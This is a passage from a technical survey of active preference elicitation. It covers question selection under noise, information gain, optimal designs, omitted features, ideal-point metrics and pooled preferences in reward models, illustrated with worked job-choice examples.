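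Centroids are hard to compute when there are many features, so Shi and Knox propose two substitutes from convex optimisation. The *analytic centre* is the point that maximises the product of the distances to the boundaries. The *volumetric centre* is the point that maximises the volume of an ellipsoid around it, whose shape depends on how close each boundary is. Shi and Knox recommend the analytic centre for most reward functions, which have few features, and the volumetric centre when answers are very expensive.

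Shi and Knox state that both methods need on the order of d log κ questions, where κ = dR/ε, R is the radius of the starting region and ε is the tolerance. Atkinson and Vaidya's 1995 bound for the analytic centre is weaker because the logarithm is squared. Shi and Knox do not test either method on people or in simulation.

A centre determines a point on a question's boundary but not the boundary's angle, and the angle can make a large difference. After the three answers in the job example, the feasible set is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Its centroid, which for a triangle is also the analytic centre, is (2/3, 1/4, 1/12). The boundaries of both questions below pass through this point.

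| Next trade offered | Answer under w* | Share of the area left | Longest distance across |
|---|---|---|---|
| gain 1 free time, lose 3 commute | refuse | 1/2 | 0.64 |
| gain 1 pay, lose 2 free time and 2 commute | refuse | 5/9 | 0.41 |

The trade between free time and commute removes more area, but it cuts the triangle lengthwise. The trade involving pay cuts across the triangle, so it bounds the error much better. Standard guarantees for centre methods ensure only that the final region is too small to contain a ball of radius ε, and a region that thin can still be long. To bound the error in the weights, the analyst should choose comparisons whose boundaries cut across the set's longest direction.

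All of these methods assume that the analyst can construct a pair with any difference vector. Shi and Knox do this by describing imaginary trajectories, as in "would you rather" questions. They can stretch a trade to make its size meaningful, round its numbers to make it readable, or shift both options towards familiar cases. Stretching and shifting leave the direction of the difference vector unchanged, and rounding changes it only slightly. Constructing a pair is harder when the features come from a neural network, because the analyst must find two texts whose embeddings differ by exactly the required vector. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for language models.

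### The best question is often the hardest to answer

Bisection requires every answer to be right, but it quickly leads to questions that are nearly ties. Suppose the person from the first example answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, with a weight vector ten times as long as the noise level and difference vectors of length one. They err on at most 8% of random pairs, but their accuracy falls almost to chance on the questions chosen by bisection.

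| Question | Boundary | Arc left if all answers are right | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 45° | 94% |
| 2 | 22.5° | 22.5° | 74% |
| 3 | 33.8° | 11.3° | 71% |
| 4 | 28.1° | 5.6° | 52% |
| 5 | 30.9° | 2.8° | 60% |
| 7 | 28.8° | 0.7° | 51% |
| 10 | 28.6° | 0.09° | 50.2% |

The chance of ten right answers in a row is about 0.5%.

Bisection also cannot correct for an earlier answer that was wrong or no longer holds. Suppose a person's direction is 30° at the first question, and the person correctly answers that it is below 45°. The person's preferences then change, and the direction becomes 50°. Every later boundary is below 45°, so the person always answers that the direction is above it, and after ten questions the analyst is left with the arc from 44.91° to 45°. This arc is as short as it would be if the person's preferences had not changed, but it misses the current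 direction by 5°. The same would happen if the direction had been 50° all along and the person had answered the first question wrongly. A long run of answers on the same side is a warning sign, and asking the first question again would often reveal the problem.

A larger trade can make the answer more reliable without moving the boundary. Under the Bradley–Terry model, doubling every difference in a pair doubles the utility difference. But the analyst would have to make the trade about 137 times larger to reach 75% accuracy on the tenth question, and few features have a wide enough range to allow that.

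People may also find very different options hard to compare. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, build this into their noise model. They assume that each person prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal point in feature space, rather than the option with the higher weighted sum. The noise in judging each option grows with the square of its distance from the ideal point. If the ideal point is a distance s from the analyst's estimate of it, and the two options lie on the same line at a distance r on either side of the estimate, the answer is most reliable when r = s. Placing the options at a tenth of that distance or ten times that distance weakens the signal by about 73%.

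The Bradley–Terry model with linear utility does not penalise distant options in this way, so an analyst using it will favour large trades, even if the people answering find them confusing.

### Repeating a question

The simplest way to guard against errors is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. This takes few repeats if the error rate is the same for every question. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people make the same choice between risky options about 75–85% of the time when asked again. If errors were independent and equally common on all pairs, people would be choosing their preferred option about 85–92% of the time. With 90% accuracy, asking each of ten questions seven times, for 70 answers in total, gives a 97% chance that all ten majority answers are right.

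Errors that become more common near a tie require many more questions. Ge and colleagues repeat each question enough times that a clear majority would emerge if w* were further than about ε/√d from the boundary. If there is no clear majority, the algorithm treats the boundary as close to w* and moves on to the next dimension. The number of repeats is proportional to 1/(p₀ − 1/2)², where p₀ is the chance of a right answer at that distance.

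Ge and colleagues' theorem does not imply the total they give for the Bradley–Terry model, which grows only like √d/ε. Near a tie, the logistic function has a slope of 1/4, so p₀ exceeds one half by only about ε/(4√d), and the number of repeats per question must grow like d/ε². With three features scored from 0 to 1, a noise level of 1 and a target error of 0.05, the formula in their proof gives about 270,000 repeats for each of ten questions. The example is extreme, because no utility difference in it can exceed the noise level, and the proof's constants are larger than necessary. But halving the target error still quadruples the number of repeats, so bisection loses its exponential advantage.

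A better method could need fewer questions but could not restore that advantage. The Fisher information in an answer measures how precisely the answer can determine the utility difference. If a person accepts a trade with probability p, this information is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. For the person in the table, whose weight vector and trades limit utility differences to 10, even the best possible questions need about 130 answers for a standard error of 1° and about 13,000 for 0.1°. Choosing questions well therefore reduces the error by a constant factor. But when the noise depends on how close the options are in utility and the size of trades is limited, the error after n answers still falls like n^(−1/2), as it does for random comparisons with a known link.

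In the same formula, p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, so a tie is the most informative trade of its size for measuring a utility difference precisely. A single answer to it is close to a coin flip, but a long-run frequency of 50% shows that the boundary passes exactly through w*. Near ties therefore help an analyst refine an estimate that is already close, but they are a poor way to rule out half the feasible set with one answer when little is known.

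### Volume removal and information gain

Researchers in robotics usually handle errors by assigning a probability to every weight vector instead of keeping a feasible set. Each answer makes some vectors more probable and others less, without permanently excluding any. The researchers then have to choose which pair of trajectories to show next.

A popular rule, *volume removal*, is to choose the pair whose answer is expected to remove the most probability. A pair's score is 1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)², where p̄ is the probability of choosing the first option, averaged over the analyst's current beliefs about the weights. The score is highest when p̄ is 1/2.

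*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) points out that this rule gives the highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories, because everyone would choose each of them half the time, even though the answer reveals nothing. The paper concludes that volume removal has worked in practice only because the software tends to stop at some other pair before it finds an identical one. The software can still choose pairs that are nearly identical. In one of the paper's examples, a robot needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, and it asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

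Their alternative is *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. It equals

(uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty about the answer if the weights were known),

with both terms measured in bits. The first term favours questions whose answer the robot cannot predict. The second penalises questions the person would find hard. Suppose the robot thinks the weights are equally likely to be (1, 1/2) or (1, −1/2), the pair from the earlier ±1 example, and answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a noise level of 1.

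| Difference vector | Chance of accepting under each weight vector | Volume-removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 62%, 38% | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| (0, 4) | 88%, 12% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| (1, 1) | 82%, 62% | 0.40 | 0.03 |

Volume removal does not distinguish between the first three questions, although the third is more than ten times as valuable as the second. Information gain takes no longer to compute than volume removal.

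Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal and information gain in four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets. They drew 100 true weight vectors at random, simulated noisy answers, and used each rule to choose from 500,000 candidate pairs. They learned the weights faster with information gain in every task. Volume removal also led to more wrong answers than choosing pairs at random, while information gain led to slightly fewer. Adding an "about equal" option helped volume removal, because identical trajectories no longer got the top score, but information gain still did better.

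They then tested the rules on people, with 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real robot arm reaching among obstacles. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in a random order, without knowing which rule produced which question. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

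These studies were small, and participants first ranked the features in words, a step Bıyık and colleagues included to encourage consistent answers. The method also depends on the assumed noise model, which the robot uses to judge which questions are easy. A robot that assumes too little noise will again ask about near ties and give the replies too much weight.

The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and prove that the robot should stop when no remaining question has a gain larger than its penalty. A series of questions provides at most the sum of the information each would provide if asked now, so if no single question's gain exceeds its penalty, the total gain from a series can't exceed its total penalty.

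Later work changes the robot's assumptions or what it can show. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot assumes before each query that the person will pay more attention to some features than others. It then uses information gain to steer the query towards trajectories that differ on the features whose weights are still unclear.

Nadagouda and colleagues construct the best pair directly instead of scoring a long list of candidates. They centre the two options on the current estimate of the person's ideal point, separate them along the direction of greatest uncertainty, and search only for the best distance between them. In simulations with four features, their method did about as well as an earlier construction method when noise was very low and clearly better when noise was higher, although the earlier method was designed for a different noise model. Their method also beat random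 questions and questions from a fixed pool in tuning the controller of a simulated wheeled robot.

### Designing a set of questions

Another approach is to treat the questionnaire as an experiment and choose how often to use each available pair. If a pair with difference vector x makes up a share λ of the questions, it contributes λp(1 − p)xxᵀ to the average information matrix, where p is the chance of accepting the trade. The inverse of the average matrix, divided by the number of answers, approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights. Designs differ in which feature of the matrix they optimise.

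A *D-optimal* design maximises the determinant, which minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid. An *E-optimal* design maximises the smallest eigenvalue, which minimises the length of the ellipsoid's longest axis. Suppose some pairs differ only in pay, by one point, the others differ only in free time, by a tenth of a point, and every answer is close to 50–50. The D-optimal design uses both types equally often, and after n answers the variances are about 8/n for the weight on pay and 800/n for the weight on free time. The E-optimal design uses 99% of the questions for free time and makes both variances about 404/n. This nearly halves the larger variance but makes the variance for pay about 50 times larger.

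The D-optimal design has the same weakness as cutting for area, since a region with a small volume can still have a long axis. The E-optimal design is better for an analyst who needs every weight, though not for one who cares mostly about pay. Neither design can be fully worked out in advance because p depends on the unknown weights, so the analyst has to start with a guess and update the design as answers arrive.

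Developers who collect comparisons for language models often want instead a reward model that picks the better response in every pair. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the usual designs serve this goal badly. Many recent methods use D-optimal designs or *G-optimal* ones, which minimise the largest variance among the predicted utility differences. Both depend on how wide the confidence intervals are, but not on where they lie. Suppose the analyst is confident that one pair's utility difference is between 1 and 5, and that another's is between −0.2 and 0.4. A G-optimal design focuses on the first pair because its interval is wider, even though only the second pair's better response is still uncertain.

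Zhao and Jun divide the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its true utility difference and choose the design that minimises the largest ratio. Because the true differences are unknown, their algorithm has to approximate this design as it learns. Their guarantee on the number of labels it needs depends on how close in utility the pairs in the dataset are, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. They also prove a lower bound on the number of labels, and the leading term of their guarantee matches it up to a constant that depends on how extreme the utility differences can be. In tests on real preference datasets and synthetic data, this algorithm and a simpler greedy version needed fewer labels than existing methods.

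Near ties also require many labels here. Halving the smallest utility difference roughly quadruples the number of labels if nothing else changes, and the theory excludes exact ties. The method suits developers who will use the reward model on similar pairs, but it is less suitable for anyone who wants to read the weights themselves, because it stops once it finds any vector in the same cell as w*.

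### When only existing options are available

An analyst who cannot invent options must choose from a fixed set of comparisons, which limits how precisely the weights can be determined. With two features that differ by whole numbers up to 10, these comparisons divide the non-negative weight directions into 64 intervals. Six well-chosen questions are enough to find the right interval, but further questions cannot narrow it.

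Using the features can still greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. A hundred jobs with three features form 4,950 pairs, whose boundaries divide the possible weights into at most about 24.5 million cells. If every question halved the number of remaining cells, 25 answers would be enough to determine the complete ranking. A sorting method that ignores the features needs at least 525 comparisons in the worst case.

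However, the menu may contain no pair that nearly halves the cells. The analyst then has to rely on inferring answers from earlier ones. As in the example of ranked jobs, the differences between neighbours in a ranking can determine how a new option compares with the best one. If they imply that the new option is no better, the analyst can drop it without asking. The *conic dimension* of a menu limits the length of a ranked list in which no option could have been dropped this way using only the options ranked above it.

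For whole-number features, a counting argument shows that this limit is finite. A ranked list of k options with d yes-or-no features has k − 1 differences between neighbours, and there are 2^(k−1) ways to pick some of these differences and add them up. Each feature's total can take at most k values, so there are at most k^d different sums. Once 2^(k−1) exceeds k^d, two selections must have the same sum. Subtracting one selection from the other expresses the lowest difference involved as a combination of higher ones, with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. Adding all the higher differences to this combination gives the total drop from the best option to the lower option in that lowest difference. The coefficients are now 0, 1 or 2. Because none is negative, the ranking of the higher options already implied that the best option beats this lower one.

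With 40 yes-or-no features, the limit is at most 336 options, however long the menu is. To search a menu of a million options, the analyst can rank a random sample of 672 and drop every option that the ranking shows to be no better than the sample's best. Each round removes at least half the menu on average. Repeating this until the menu is short takes about 60,000 comparisons, compared with 999,999 for checking each option against the best so far. That is still too many questions to ask a person, but it is a bound for the worst case. Doubling the menu adds only one more round.

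Choosing a policy for allocating donor hearts also means choosing from a restricted set of options, because a real policy could produce only some combinations of outcomes. The heart-transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues asked each person about 40 questions, which is few enough for one person to answer and far closer to the number needed with bisection than with random comparisons.

When the ideal pair is not available, Nadagouda and colleagues show that replacing each of its options with the nearest existing one can fail, because the two replacements may differ in a direction unrelated to the original trade-off. They instead look for pairs that lose little information compared with the ideal pair, and compute the exact information gain only for the best candidates. In a simulation with ten features and 500 options, a nearest-neighbour method did just as well as theirs. With only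 100 options, the nearest-neighbour method stopped improving after a while, but theirs performed about as well as a search through every pair and took less time.

They also tried a version for many features on summaries of Reddit posts, each represented by 128 numbers. It predicted preferences about as accurately as a search through every pair, again in less time. This test used the choices of one randomly selected user, so it is better evidence about computing time than about how well the method works across people.

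Some analysts can create new options to compare. *CRED* (2026) chooses both the environment and the trajectories a robot shows in it, using information gain to evaluate the resulting comparison. In a navigation task, for example, the map must include gravel roads to reveal how much weight a person puts on avoiding gravel. If the map has a short gravel route and a long paved one, that weight decides which route the person prefers.

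## When one weight vector over the listed features does not exist

So far we have assumed that some weight vector over the listed features explains the person's preferences, apart from errors. There may be no such vector if the person also cares about something the analyst left out, if a feature is good only up to a point, or if the answers come from many people with different weights. The analyst can still compute an estimate, and more answers will often make it more precise without making it right.

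### An omitted feature

Suppose the analyst lists some features and omits others. Let x₁ and x₂ be the listed and omitted parts of the difference vector, and let w₁ and w₂ be the person's weights on them. The differences are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Let Σ₁₁ be the covariance matrix of the listed differences, and let Σ₁₂ contain their covariances with the omitted ones.

The best prediction of x₂ from x₁ is then Σ₂₁Σ₁₁⁻¹x₁, where Σ₂₁ is the transpose of Σ₁₂, and the prediction error e is independent of x₁. Replacing x₂ with the prediction plus e gives

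w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ = (w₁ + Σ₁₁⁻¹Σ₁₂w₂)·x₁ + w₂·e.

The analyst sees only x₁, so w₂·e looks like noise. It has a median of zero and the same normal distribution for every pair. If the person makes no errors, the answers therefore fit a normal link perfectly, but with weights w₁ + Σ₁₁⁻¹Σ₁₂w₂ instead of w₁. Even maximum score, which assumes little about the noise, converges to the direction of these weights.

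In the job example, suppose the analyst lists free time and commute but omits pay, which has a weight of 0.55. All three differences have variance 1, and commute is uncorrelated with the other two. If the correlation between pay and free time is ρ, the recovered weight on free time is 0.30 + 0.55ρ.

| Correlation between pay and free time | Recovered weights on free time and commute | Answers these weights get wrong | Answers (0.30, 0.15) gets wrong |
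|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.30, 0.15) | 33% | 33% |
| −0.4 | (0.08, 0.15) | 40% | 42% |
| −0.8 | (−0.14, 0.15) | 32% | 55% |

At a correlation of −0.8, better-paid jobs usually offer less free time. The person often takes them for the pay, so the analyst concludes that the person dislikes free time. Testing the estimate on new pairs from the same job market would not reveal the mistake, because the wrong weights predict those answers much better than the true weights on the two listed features. The mistake would matter to an employer who used the estimate to decide whether to offer more free time at the same pay. An analyst who writes the questions can avoid the problem by giving both jobs in each pair the same pay.

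Matthews and Badi (2014), in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, derive almost the same formula for people whose answers already contain logistic errors, except that all the recovered weights are divided by √(1 + c²s²), where s² is the variance of w₂·e and c is about 0.59. The formula is a close approximation for a logistic link and is exact for a normal link with c = 1. Random assignment in a clinical trial makes the treatment uncorrelated with the patients' omitted traits, but the estimated effect still shrinks. In one simulation with two omitted traits, a true effect of 0.5 came out as 0.43 when each trait had a weight of 0.5, and as 0.21 when each had a weight of 2. This shrinkage is less serious for preference weights because it changes only the length of the vector, which makes the person look more careless but leaves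 the tradeoffs the same.

If the features are not Gaussian, the leftover term can depend on x₁ even when the two are uncorrelated. Different estimation methods may then give different vectors.

### When the feasible set empties

An analyst who treats answers as error-free may instead find that no weight vector fits them. Suppose the same person accepts the three trades below, and the analyst again doesn't know about pay.

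| Free time | Commute | Pay (not listed) | True utility difference | Condition the analyst infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | free time + commute ≥ 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | free time ≤ 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.40 | commute ≤ 0 |

Any two of these conditions are compatible, but only the zero vector satisfies all three. The listed parts of the difference vectors sum to zero, so their utility differences would have to as well, which is impossible if all three preferences are strict.

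If no weight vector fits all the answers, either an answer or the model is wrong, and the analyst can often find out which. By Helly's theorem, if a list of strict answers rules out every vector of d weights, some d + 1 of those answers are enough to do so. The analyst can find these answers and ask those questions again. If the person changes an answer, the contradiction probably came from a slip. If the person stands by all of them, the analyst should ask what else differed between the options.

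With two listed features, 20 comparisons allow at most 40 of the 1,048,576 possible answer patterns, so if someone's choices had nothing to do with those features, their answers would almost certainly fit no weight vector. But with enough features, the difference vectors can be linearly independent, and then each possible pattern has a weight vector that fits it. If the features are the 4,096 numbers in a LLaMA 7B embedding, the first 4,096 answers may fit some weight vector whatever they are.

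Bisection never tests the model, because each question cuts through the middle of the feasible set and either answer leaves part of it. An analyst who uses bisection should also ask some questions whose answers the earlier ones already imply. In the original job example, the three answers imply that the person would accept one more point of pay for one less point of commute, so a refusal would leave the feasible set empty.

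The feasible set can stay non-empty despite an omitted feature, however many random pairs the person compares. If the listed features determine the omitted one exactly, then e is zero and the answers contain no contradictions. Suppose pay always falls by half a point for each extra point of free time. The person then answers as if the weights on free time and commute were (0.025, 0.15), and the feasible set can shrink to that direction. The analyst would conclude that commute counts six times as much as free time, when free time actually counts twice as much as commute. The set also stays non-empty if w₂·e varies but is always too small to reverse an answer. In the Gaussian example, w₂·e is sometimes large enough to reverse one, so random pairs will eventually empty the set.

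### When more is not always better

A linear model can also fail because the person has a favourite amount of a feature. Suppose someone's utility from free time t is −(t − 5)², so 5 points is ideal. They prefer 3 points to 2, but 7 points to 8. Both pairs differ by one point, so a linear model with free time as its only feature predicts that they will choose the option with more free time in both pairs or in neither.

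The sign of the fitted weight on free time depends on which jobs the person sees. If free time is normally distributed across jobs with a mean of 3, the person usually chooses the job with more of it, but if the mean is 7, the person usually chooses the job with less. Two analysts studying different job markets could therefore reach opposite conclusions, even with plenty of data.

Adding t² as a feature solves this. Since −(t − 5)² = 10t − t² − 25 and the constant cancels in comparisons, the utility is linear in t and t² with weights (10, −1). The favourite amount is 10/(2 × 1) = 5. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change this ratio, so the analyst can find the favourite amount without knowing the scale of the weights.

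In *ideal-point models*, such as the one Nadagouda and colleagues assume, people prefer options closer to a favourite point u. With several features, the squared distance from option z to u is

(z − u)ᵀM(z − u).

The symmetric matrix M, called the metric, determines how much each feature counts and how features interact. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, give the example of a shoe buyer whose preferred material depends on the price. They prove that for a given M, the point u is identified if and only if M is positive definite, meaning that an option gets worse as it moves away from u in any direction. If the person doesn't care about some direction, the answers can't show where u lies along it, but that position doesn't affect any choice.

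*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) uses the same trick as the free-time example. Expanding the squared distance gives zᵀMz − 2(Mu)·z plus a constant, which is linear in the entries of M and Mu. The unknowns are therefore the weights on the d features and their d(d + 1)/2 squares and products. With ten features, there are 55 unknowns in M and ten in Mu. If people could report exact utility differences, one person would have to make at least 65 comparisons involving at least 66 options to determine them.

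People who share a metric but have different favourite points can split the comparisons needed to estimate the metric. With 55 people, 11 exact comparisons each are enough if the options are generic and the pairs are suitably chosen. Ten locate the person's favourite point, and the other contributes to the shared metric. Canal and colleagues also prove that the estimates converge when people give only noisy choices, if the link function is known and there are enough generic options.

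The shared metric was tested on 48 people's preferences among 37 colours, described by lightness and two colour scales. The learned metric predicted choices better than ordinary distance did, even though the colour scales were designed so that ordinary distance matches how different colours look. It depended mostly on lightness. Separate metrics for each person predicted better after many answers, but the shared metric did slightly better with fewer than 20 pairs per person.

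The metric can become impossible to learn if each person makes slightly fewer comparisons. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves that if each person makes at most d comparisons between generic options, the answers give no information about M, even with infinitely many people and exact utility differences. With ten features, nothing about M can be learned from ten comparisons by each of a million people, but 11 by each of 55 people can be enough.

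This happens because each new person adds d unknowns, the coordinates of their favourite point. Replacing M with any other metric changes the predicted utility differences. If the person makes at most d comparisons, and the difference vectors of those comparisons are linearly independent, the analyst can always cancel these changes exactly by moving the favourite point.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem when options fall into groups that each vary in only a few directions. In the simplest case, all the options in a group lie on one line, and two exact comparisons within the group determine the person's favourite position on the line and how heavily distance along it counts. Repeating this for 55 lines in sufficiently varied directions would determine a metric for ten features, with two comparisons per person.

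### Answers pooled from many people

Developers of reward models usually combine answers from many people and fit one score to each response. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean information that affects the answers but is missing from the model, such as the identity of the person answering. An omitted feature is another example. They describe a chatbot for college applicants that asks users whether they want to see information about a grant for low-income students. Most of its users have high incomes, so most prefer other content.

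Suppose the grant information is worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and nothing to the rest, while the alternative is worth 1 to everyone. The grant information has the higher average utility, 2 compared with 1. But 80% of users choose the alternative, so a Bradley–Terry fit puts it ahead by log 4, or about 1.4. The fitted score depends on how many people prefer each option, not on how much they would gain.

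Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more options, if every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores rank the options by *Borda count*, the average share of people who prefer an option to each of the others. They propose estimating a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. When they trained such a model on a mixture of answers about helpfulness and answers about harmlessness, it detected the conflict between the two goals without labels showing which goal each answer concerned. But the estimated ranges depend on modelling assumptions, since pairwise choices alone cannot determine both the mean and the spread of a response's utility.

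If utilities are linear, one answer per person can reveal more than a Borda ranking. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* assumes that each person has a weight vector of length one and that the analyst can ask about difference vectors in every direction. It uses the averaging method described earlier to prove that one comparison per person then identifies the population's mean weight vector. If the analyst draws directions uniformly, each person's average is proportional to that person's weights, so the population's average is proportional to the mean weight vector. An error of ε requires at most on the order of d/ε² people.

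The mean weight vector may not describe anyone's preferences. If half the people care only about pay and half only about free time, the mean gives the two features equal weight. It is still useful for choosing an option, because the option with the highest utility under the mean weights also has the highest average utility in the population. However, setting every vector's length to one gives people with strong and weak preferences equal influence on the mean. The comparisons do not justify this choice, and it would remove the differences in intensity that mattered in the grant example.

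When directions are uniform, a linear Bradley–Terry fit also points in the direction of the mean. The fit has to match the average of the answered difference vectors, and by symmetry only a vector in the mean's direction can do so. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that, with other sets of pairs, Bradley–Terry fitting and broad generalisations of it can violate basic axioms for combining preferences. One of these axioms, Pareto optimality, requires that if everyone prefers A to B, the combined ranking must place A above B. The mean weight vector always satisfies it, because an average of positive utility differences is positive. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a different way to fit a linear reward, which violates Pareto optimality less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model.

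### One answer or two from each person

To measure how much people disagree, the analyst needs the second moment of the weights, the average of wwᵀ over the population, as well as the mean. Together, they determine how widely people's utilities for an option vary. The analyst cannot identify the second moment from one comparison per person.

Suppose half the population has the weight vector w and the other half has −w. Whenever one half accepts a trade, the other half refuses it, so every question produces a 50–50 split. A population whose weight vectors are spread evenly over all directions also splits 50–50 on every question. The table shows the results when the analyst asks each person two questions, with difference vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1).

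| Population | Accept each trade | Accept both | Accept only the first | Accept only the second | Accept neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| half (0.8, 0.6), half (−0.8, −0.6) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| half (0.8, −0.6), half (−0.8, 0.6) | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| spread evenly over all directions | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

No number of single answers could distinguish these populations, even though their members disagree about very different things. An option with features (0.8, 0.6) has a utility of 1 or −1 for everyone in the first population, but only 0.28 or −0.28 in the second. The pairs of answers do separate all three populations.

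*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* proves that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weight vectors, not just its second moment. Single answers identify the average of any product of an odd number of weights, such as w₁ or w₁²w₂. A product of an even number of weights, such as w₁w₂, splits into two odd ones. The analyst uses one answer for each part and averages the results, which works only if both answers come from the same person. Together, these averages determine the distribution.

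Learning the whole distribution this way may still be impractical. With ten features, the upper bound on the number of people needed to estimate the averages of all products of three weights is of order 100 if each person answers three questions, but of order 285 billion if each answers two, ignoring constants, logarithms and the desired accuracy. A better method might need far fewer people. Alternatively, the analyst can ask each person once whether one option is better than another by more than a fixed amount. For almost any fixed amount, the answers also identify the distribution, but the paper gives no bound on how many people this takes.

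One ordinary answer per person is enough to determine the distribution of weights if no two people can have opposite weights. Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, show that single answers determine, for each direction w, the density of people at w minus the density at −w. If everyone likes higher pay, w and −w cannot both occur, so this difference determines the distribution. The analyst can test such an assumption, because it implies that there is some trade everyone would accept, such as a raise with no other changes. The method needs features that vary without limit, and small errors in the measured choice frequencies can produce large errors in the estimated distribution.

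Tatli, Chen and Vinayak (2024), in *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries*, also ask each person only one question, but they use a fixed list of pairs and assume that each person has a favourite point. Each pair has a boundary halfway between its two options, and these boundaries divide the space into regions. They aim to find the share of people whose favourite point lies in each region.

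With one feature, the analyst can work out what share of people has a favourite amount in each range. If 30% of people prefer 2 points of free time to 4, their favourite amount is below 3. If 60% prefer 4 points to 6, their favourite amount is below 5, so 30% of people have a favourite between 3 and 5. With two or more features, the boundaries can cross, and there are usually too many regions to work out the share of people in each from the answers. Three lines can divide a plane into seven regions, but the analyst knows only three shares from the answers and that the shares of all seven regions add up to 100%.

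The analyst can still bound the share of people in each region. If 80% of people are on one side of a boundary and 70% are on one side of another, between 50% and 70% are in the region where those two sides overlap. Tatli and colleagues also give a condition under which the shares are unique. For example, if everyone is on the same side of the first boundary, the split at the second boundary determines the share in each region.

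These results differ from those of *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* because the obstacles are different. Tatli and colleagues' boundaries can be anywhere in the space. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, knowing the share of people on each side of every possible boundary would determine the whole distribution of favourite points. The fixed list of pairs prevents this. In the linear model, every boundary passes through the origin, so w and −w are always on opposite sides. Asking about more pairs cannot remove this obstacle, but a second answer from each person can. A fixed list would create an additional problem there, because identifying the mean with one answer per person generally requires questions in every direction.

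### What a reward model learns when Bradley–Terry fails

Pooled answers can be inconsistent even when each person's answers are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A > B > C, another third rank them B > C > A, and the rest rank them C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, so the Bradley–Terry ranking depends on which pairs the developer collects.

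| Pairs compared | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|
| all three, equally often | A, B and C tie |
| A with B, and B with C | A, B, C |
| B with C, and C with A | B, C, A |
| C with A, and A with B | C, A, B |

In the last three rows, the scores fit the collected data perfectly, so the developer has no sign that anything is wrong.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, Bradley–Terry training finds the reward whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In such cases, the learned reward therefore reflects both people's preferences and the developer's choice of pairs. If the true probabilities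 fit a Bradley–Terry model, the weighting does not affect which probabilities the training finds for those pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley–Terry model is correct if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are independent of each other. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of being drawn as a winner to its probability of being drawn as a loser. Independence fails if a developer creates each winner by editing the loser. Bradley–Terry could still fit such data, but they recommend treating strong dependence as a warning sign.

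The estimated reward can stabilize even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. In one experiment, Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of choice probabilities with the same closest Bradley–Terry reward, but only one set followed the model. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned rewards approached that reward about equally well in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was right, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when it was wrong. A developer could detect this difference by comparing the predicted probabilities with how often people chose each response, as long as the dataset included enough repeated comparisons of the same pairs.

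## When the remaining uncertainty does not matter

The three answers about jobs left an eighth of the triangle of possible weights. That is a lot of uncertainty about the person, but it may not affect the analyst's task. If the task is to predict more answers of the same kind, or to choose between two particular jobs, all the remaining weight vectors may lead to the same result.

### Predicting answers and recovering weights

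Ge and colleagues aim to predict answers rather than recover the weights because, they note, later tasks such as recommendation often use a utility function only to rank alternatives.

If the answers contain no errors, prediction is possible even from dominated pairs, although such pairs can make it impossible to recover the weights. Wrong weight vectors that fit many answers rarely mispredict new pairs from the same source.

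This reasoning fails when the source of pairs changes. If an estimate mispredicts 1% of the old pairs, and no kind of pair is more than 20 times as common in the new source, it mispredicts at most 20% of the new pairs. If the new source includes pairs that the old one never produced, there is no such limit. In the earlier table of pay and free time, the weights (1, 0) mispredicted 7.2% of pairs when the two features had a correlation of +0.9, but 42.8% when the correlation was −0.9.

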